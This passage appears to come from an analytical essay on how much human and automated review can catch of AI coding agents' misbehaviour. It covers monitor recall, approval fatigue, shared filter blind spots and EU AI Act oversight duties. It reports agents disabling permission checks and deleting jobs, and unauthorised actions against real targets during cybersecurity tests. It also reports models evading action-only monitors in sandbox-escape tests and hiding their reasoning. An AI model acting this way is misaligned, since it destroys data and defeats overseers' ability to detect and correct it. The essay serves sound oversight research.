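It is also hard to measure how much the filter misses. In the original example, the unflagged records include 20 bad ones, or about one in 50,000. To show that the rate was no higher than that, reviewers would have to read about 150,000 unflagged records without finding a bad one, according to the rule for audit samples. This would take the whole team more than five weeks, even if reviewers never overlooked anything. Planting known bad records takes much less work, but it measures recall only for the kinds of misbehaviour that the testers thought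 of.

### Company figures on monitoring

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI used its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to check coding agents' actions and reasoning after each session. Over five months, the model screened tens of millions of records and sent people roughly 1,000 alerts about suspicious cases. If the total was 30 million records, the model screened about 200,000 a day and raised about seven alerts a day. At 15 minutes per alert, one person could review a day's alerts in under two hours.

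Human time wasn't the main limit on this system. But if one in 10,000 records had been seriously bad, there would have been 3,000 bad records, and the 1,000 alerts could have included at most a third of them. Either serious misbehaviour was rarer than that or the filter missed most of it.

OpenAI has since added more automated checks. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers before the human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. More layers can reduce false alarms, but each can miss bad records. If a record had to pass through all four layers, and each passed on 90% of the bad records it received, only 66% of the bad records would reach a person.

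Anthropic's human review is also small. Its monitoring system sends researchers about 50 records a week, according to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 12.5 hours a week. The company monitors some traffic completely and samples the rest. The table shows how many of 100 bad records people would find if the automated monitor and the reviewers each caught 80% of those they saw and only one step in each record revealed the problem.

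| Anthropic's internal traffic | Share monitored | Found per 100 bad records |
|---|---|---|
| Extended-reasoning output from common agent tools | 100% | 64 |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% | 16 |
| Other extended-reasoning output with signs of tool use | 5% | 3.2 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 0.13 |
| Everything else | 0.02% | 0.013 |

Long records give a sampling system more chances to include evidence of a problem. If ten steps reveal the same problem and each is sampled separately, sampling 25% of steps gives a 94% chance of including at least one of them, while sampling 0.2% gives a 2% chance. ai.rud.is reports that the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

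Some work isn't monitored. At Anthropic, an agent on a sensitive computing cluster started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of it from the damage. The company thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A larger review team couldn't have found the problem earlier, because it would have had no records to read.

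Retrospective searches show how much work people would have to do without automation. While investigating break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The assumed team of 200, spending 15 minutes on each transcript, would have needed about nine years of 250 working days to read them. The search found the same four incidents the company already knew about, including one from January 2026 that it had discovered only in August.

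Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million, but that counts only one kind of failure. In a UK AI Security Institute test with safeguards turned off, 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12, led to unauthorised action against real targets on the internet, according to ai.rud.is. The assumed rate of one in 10,000 lies between these two rates, neither of which describes ordinary use.

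### The workforce that trains models

AI companies already pay for far more human judgement during training than their monitoring systems use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers eleven months of this work in 2025 and 2026. ai.rud.is reports that about 50,000 people took part. That averages roughly 2,660 exchanges per person, or eight a day. If each exchange took five minutes, the work would have taken about 11 million hours.

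If all 50,000 workers spent five hours a day reading agents' records at 15 minutes each, they could read a million a day. A company with that volume could in principle have everything read, but at an assumed $50 an hour it would cost $12.5 million a day. Rating a chatbot's answers also doesn't qualify someone to recognise sabotage in a large program. Outside vendors vetted these workers, and giving them access to confidential code would create a security risk.

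Their work also needed checking. The setting that disabled the biological-weapons filters had also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. The Next Web reports that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 high-risk transcripts in the later review. One person could read those in about 60 five-hour days, but couldn't tell from them how many harmful exchanges the model had missed.

### Approval fatigue

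Coding agents can also ask users for permission before acting. This gives people a chance to prevent harm, but it can interrupt them hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue," where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If one in 1,000 requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer could approve 99.9% of them.

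A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the tool and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Testers rejected it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 earlier requests. Fatigue is a likely reason, though testers who approve quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also used the results to support making automated approval the default in its own product.

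A second check by the testers would have added little. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, which would have raised the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. They rejected 5% of those commands, compared with 15% of the ones the classifier blocked, so people and software tended to miss the same commands.

How a company combines the two checks matters even more. If the system had stopped a command only when both the classifier and the tester objected, it would have stopped 13%. A warning from the classifier would probably make people look more closely, though. The reviewers in the earlier example also have 15 minutes to investigate each flagged record, so they should do better than users trying to finish other work. If they recognised only 13.6% of the bad records they read, they would find 11 a day instead of 64.

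People may pay more attention when they make fewer, larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect preferences rather than safety concerns. But a person who reviews one plan and a few high-risk actions has more time for each than someone who approves every command.

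Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks, and Anthropic used some of the results to improve it. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were designed to get past the classifier, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What carries over from content moderation

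The capacity formula and the trade-off between a filter's recall and its false alarms apply to agents as well as posts. The rarity of bad output is a problem in both settings. In the original example, only 2% of the flagged records are bad, so reviewers spend most of the day reading harmless ones.

But agents' records can be much longer than posts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* warns that models that work for a long time have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of one such model, the company saw failures that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access and added monitoring of whole records, because a series of steps can be harmful even if each looks acceptable alone. If a proper review takes two hours instead of 15 minutes, the team of 200 can read only 500 records a day and finds eight of the 100 bad ones.

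Companies also can't ask a crowd to review the records, because a record may contain private code or customer data, and judging it well often requires knowing the system the agent was changing. Without a crowd, companies avoid partisan voting but lose the benefit of averaging many people's views. Using three reviewers per record would raise accuracy from 80% to about 90% if their errors were independent. But the team could then read only a third of the flagged records, so it would find 24 bad ones instead of 64.

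Moderators can remove a harmful post after a few hours and still prevent many later views. An agent can delete data or publish a password in seconds, and catching this later mainly helps prevent a repeat, because it doesn't undo the damage. A company therefore needs to block the most dangerous actions before they happen and use later review to find problems it didn't block.

The filter and the agent may be versions of the same model, or models trained on similar data, and may therefore share a blind spot. If the filter catches 95% of ordinary failures but none in the shared blind spot, and 16% of bad records fall in that blind spot, overall recall is about 80%. If a new agent makes fewer ordinary mistakes and that share rises to half, recall falls to about 48%, although the filter hasn't changed. Adding another filter with the same blind spot wouldn't catch the failures in it.

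Filters may also lose one of their best sources of evidence, the model's visible reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, which are closed test environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute found that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. If losing it reduced the example filter's recall from 80% to 50%, the team would find 40 bad records a day instead of 64, and hiring more reviewers wouldn't recover the other 24.

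### The EU AI Act's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice problems, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop the system. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

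The EU has postponed these duties for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). An ordinary coding agent generally falls outside the high-risk category.

The Act sets a minimum number of judgements for one kind of system, which identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. In the capacity formula, this raises r from one to two and halves the number of matches a team can confirm.

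For other high-risk systems, the Act doesn't set a minimum time per decision or a share of errors that overseers must catch. An overseer might have the required training and the authority to stop the system, yet approve nearly everything. Planted errors that can't cause harm would show whether this is happening.
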